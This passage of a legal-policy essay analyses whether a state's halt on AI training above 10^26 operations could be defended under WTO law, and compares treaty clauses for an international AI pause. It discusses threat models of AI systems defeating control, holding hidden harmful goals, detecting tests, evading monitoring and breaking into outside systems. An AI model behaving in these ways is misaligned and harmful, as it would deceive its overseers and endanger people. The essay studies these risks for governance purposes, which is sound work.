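| Link | Committee's figure | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train a model above 10^26 operations that could defeat attempts to control it | 0.5 | Trends in capabilities, measurements of automated AI research |
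| The model has a harmful goal, and nobody corrects it before giving the model wide access | 0.4 | Tests where models exceeded their instructions, outside reviews of monitoring |
| People fail to stop the model before it kills a very large number of them | 0.25 | Mostly theory, with some evidence from security exercises |

The result is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05, or one chance in 20. Suppose the complainant's expert agrees with LeCun that small failures will give people enough warning, and puts the last figure at 0.02. Changing that one estimate reduces the result to 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.004, or one chance in 250, which is 12.5 times smaller.

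Under the 2008 test, a tribunal may ask how the committee arrived at 0.25, but it may not substitute 0.02 because it finds LeCun more convincing, since that would be doing its own risk assessment. The Appellate Body held in the apples case that a government must support its intermediate conclusions as well as the final one, so all three links need documented reasons. The last link needs them most, because it has the least evidence and the two sides disagree about it so much. It would not be enough to report that scientists discussed the question and settled on 0.25. The committee would have to describe how such a system could kill people, which defences would stand in its way, and why those defences might fail.

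The middle link concerns models capable enough to defeat control, so the committee would be wrong to take its 0.4 directly from tests on today's models. The more capable models could be worse than today's, or better if safety methods improve. Costa Rica's assessors overlooked this kind of dependence between steps when they added up scores for steps that all had to happen.

State A does not have to use these numbers, because the hormones rulings require neither a minimum size of risk nor a numerical assessment. It could instead explain in words why each link is a real possibility. That would give the complainant fewer figures to attack, but it would also make a missing reason easier to overlook, and a tribunal will not uphold reasoning it cannot follow.

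State A would do better to publish the numbers and show that its decision holds even under the complainant's version of them. If State A has chosen to accept no more than one chance in 10,000 of such a catastrophe over ten years, 0.004 is still 40 times too high, and the disagreement over the last link doesn't change the result. A similar check helped the British agencies in the sandeel case, where seabirds still benefited under a figure close to the EU's.

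### Is computing power the right measure?

The last step is to ask whether the assessment "sufficiently warrants" the halt. The committee fears what models can do, but State A halts training based on how much computing it uses. Information Anthropic released in December 2026 makes this hard to defend. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, including some that set new performance records. State A's halt would not have stopped the training of any of these models.

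IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models, and that relying on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

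State A has two decent replies. The first is that Anthropic was describing most of its models, not all. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), points out that the largest Claude models may well have used more, so the threshold could still cover them. The second is that a rule about whether training may start needs to rely on something officials can know at the start. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, but a developer has to plan its computing in advance.

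Neither reply explains why the line should be at 10^26. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a worldwide "pause button" for training, calls total computing a key determinant of what a model can do. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also bases its limits on computing, but it prohibits training above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of State A's threshold, and requires approval starting at 10^22. Its drafters say they chose such low numbers because nobody knows at what scale models become particularly dangerous.

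A fixed threshold also goes out of date. If better methods let developers reach the same capability each year with a third of the computing needed the year before, then after two years 10^26 operations would achieve what once took 9 × 10^26. State A would have to keep lowering the threshold. If it didn't, a tribunal might fault it as the WTO panel faulted the EU for not reviewing its palm oil data in time.

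The threshold could also look protectionist. Anthropic, for example, believes that it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. If State A's leading company had such an advantage and trained its models just below the threshold, while foreign rivals needed three times as much computing for the same result, the halt would stop only the rivals. A tribunal might call that a disguised restriction on trade even if State A had never intended it.

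Other single measures also have problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects that this leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. In his example, reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan adds that developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A computing threshold can at least count both stages of training.

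State A would most likely lose at this step. A tribunal could accept everything the committee wrote about the danger and still find that the committee's evidence does not support setting the halt at 10^26 rather than at another threshold. Computing power is easier to defend as a first filter, which is how *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes to use it. Above the threshold, government institutes would examine each model, and development would stop only if they found an unacceptable risk.

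### Milder measures and the cost of the halt

The complainant would offer that arrangement as a less restrictive alternative and could propose several others. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen 2026) goes further, proposing that companies log all their computing so that auditors could check how much of it goes into making models more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown, but they think extra checks would keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

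*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes a formula in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. As a rough estimate from this formula, if reallocation cut the companies' research computing from 66 units to 20 and their research labour stayed the same, their software progress would continue at about 58% of its old speed.

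State A could reply that audits would leave in place the risk it wants to halt, as controlled use of asbestos would have done in France. METR's reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk of misalignment, and an audit does not protect against a hidden goal that it fails to detect.

That is a good argument against relying on audits instead, but it also counts against the halt. Capable models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would remain legal, and companies could run any number of smaller experiments to improve their algorithms. State A cannot easily reject a milder measure for leaving some risk if its own measure leaves just as much. To keep this argument, State A would need a lower threshold or additional rules for smaller runs.

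The halt must also contribute to its goal. In the Brazilian tyre case, the Appellate Body said a ban should be apt to make a material contribution, though the results may take years to appear. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A country with no leading developers would gain almost nothing by halting training at home. Keeping foreign models off its market would not protect its hospitals or power grid from a model that escaped control abroad.

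The same weakness affects proportionality. If a catastrophe would kill ten million people, even the complainant's probability of 0.004 implies an expected 40,000 deaths, which would justify a very expensive measure. But if State A's halt reduces that probability by only a hundredth of its value, it prevents an expected 400 deaths, and the medicines and software it delays start to matter. WTO tribunals do not require governments to show numerically that benefits exceed costs. State A should still record both, as Scotland did for its fishing ban, because a tribunal will be more suspicious of a government that never looked at the costs.

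### A temporary halt

Neither the GATT nor the GATS has an equivalent of Article 5.7, the SPS rule on provisional measures. State A could still choose to meet Article 5.7's four conditions, which would make the halt easier to defend as necessary.

The complainant would say that the evidence on AI is controversial rather than insufficient, and the Appellate Body has held that controversy alone does not make evidence insufficient. State A can answer that the safety tests are in doubt. If models can detect when they are being tested, good results no longer show that they are safe. In the hormone case, a new test for children similarly cast doubt on the older measurements that JECFA had relied on. A provisional measure also needs some positive sign of danger, and the incidents in which models broke into outside systems would supply it. The present evidence therefore supports a temporary halt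 better than a lasting one.

No tribunal has said how long such a halt could last, except that a "reasonable" period depends partly on how hard the missing information is to obtain. A timetable like this would be defensible:

- **At the start.** State A publishes the questions it cannot answer. Can evaluators find a harmful goal that researchers have deliberately planted in a model? Does the ability to evade monitoring grow with the computing used in training? Would inspectors notice a run that a company had split between several sites?
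- **After six months.** The committee reports its first results, and State A adjusts the threshold to the latest data on training efficiency.
- **After a year.** The halt expires unless a new assessment supports renewing it.

A year is short for research, but an assessment of AI models that is two years old describes models hardly anyone still uses.

The halt could also hinder the research, since banning training above the threshold would prevent anyone from finding out how such models behave. State A would have to rely on smaller models or permit some large runs under supervision. It would also have to accept unwelcome results. If evaluators turned out to be good at finding planted goals, State A should narrow or end the halt. The Statement on Superintelligence does not fit this timetable because it requires broad scientific consensus before its prohibition is lifted.

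A lasting halt on training above a fixed 10^26 operations would probably fail, mainly because of the threshold. A one-year halt would have a fair chance of passing if it used computing power as a filter, exempted models that passed agreed tests and came with a real research programme. In both cases, State A's experts being in a minority would probably matter less than how well the committee explained its reasoning.

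### When the finding binds other countries

If a dangerous model could come from anywhere, State A needs other countries to stop as well. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a treaty that would require member states to ensure that development pauses once the institutes find an unacceptable risk. A drafter might want to copy the WTO rule and let one qualified and respected minority trigger a halt in every member state.

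The WTO rule protects a government that acts on a minority scientific view in its own territory. No tribunal has extended it to measures that other countries must apply in theirs. When Europe banned hormone-treated beef, American exporters lost sales, but Americans went on eating it, and the United States never had to accept the European committee's science for its own population. The treaty would require the United States to accept a minority view at home, as if the committee's 1999 opinion had barred ranchers in Texas from using hormones.

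The WTO's deference makes sense partly because a government that bans something without good reason mostly harms its own consumers, and has to answer to them. A treaty would weaken that restraint, because a country that was behind in AI could gain from a halt that stopped the leaders. To justify the halt, it would need only a few respected scientists who sincerely believed in the danger.

A serious counterargument is that any country continuing to train AI also imposes its judgement on others, since State A's right to choose how safe to be means little if a laboratory abroad can kill its people. Druzin and colleagues go further and argue that the precautionary principle and the right to life already oblige states under international law to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. If they are right, a treaty would partly spell out an existing obligation. But a duty to reduce a risk does not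 settle which scientists should choose the remedy, and the Appellate Body declined to decide whether the precautionary principle is a rule of customary international law.

A more basic reason the deference does not carry over is that there can be respected minorities on both sides. Suppose one group of scientists finds further training too dangerous, and another finds that a halt would cause more deaths by delaying new medicines. Under WTO law, two governments can each follow the group they believe, but a treaty that covers everyone has to adopt one group's view, and a rule that a respected minority is enough does not settle which. The drafters could decide always to favour the group that wants to stop, on the ground that extinction is irreversible and a delay is not. That may be right, but they would have to argue for it directly, because nothing in the hormones rulings supports it.

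The checks in the 2008 test would carry over much better to an AI training halt. A treaty tribunal could still require rigorous work, conclusions that the evidence supports, and advisers with no stake in the result.

### Three treaty clauses compared

Imagine that twenty scientists advise the treaty's members. Five find a planned type of training dangerous, twelve do not, and three are undecided.

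| Clause | What happens in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A respected minority is enough to halt training | Training stops if the five have done rigorous work | A government can look for experts who would stop a rival |
| A halt must rest on the best available science | Training stops only if the five's work is better than the twelve's | Someone has to judge which is better |
| Training resumes only after a scientific consensus that it is safe | Training that has already stopped does not restart | The halt may never end |

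The minority clause is the fastest, which matters if a warning comes shortly before a large training run. But states are least likely to sign it, because a warning from five people could shut down a state's whole AI industry.

Members have some experience with "best available" clauses because the sandeel tribunal applied one, but that tribunal never had to choose between rival bodies of advice. Arbitrators who had to compare the five with the twelve might simply side with the larger group.

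The consensus clause concerns only how a halt ends, so drafters could combine it with either of the others. It gives the most protection against restarting too early. But if consensus means nine scientists in ten, three of the twenty can block it without producing any new evidence. Pachocki's proposal suggests a better condition. Under it, companies would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. A treaty could let training resume once evaluators had found, say, 95 of 100 planted harmful goals. A tribunal could check that count, though scientists would argue about whether planted goals resemble natural ones.

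A workable treaty might apply the clauses in sequence. A rigorous minority finding would pause the training in question for perhaps 90 days, unless two thirds of the members voted to reject it. A longer halt would have to be based on the best available science and would end at an agreed milestone. Dissenting scientists could therefore force a pause for review without deciding alone what happens afterwards.

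The choice of clause matters more in an AI treaty than at the WTO because an AI treaty is harder to enforce. Europe lost its case, kept its ban and accepted American tariffs, and the trading system survived. An AI treaty could not let a member pay compensation and carry on training, because a single dangerous model might cause the harm the treaty was meant to prevent. Members would need inspections, and Anthropic's figures suggest that these would have to cover even small clusters. backslashN worries that capable training may soon fit into clusters too small for anyone to monitor. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* already forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. A government that thinks the science is wrong is unlikely to open that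 many server rooms to foreign inspectors because five scientists out of twenty disagree with it.
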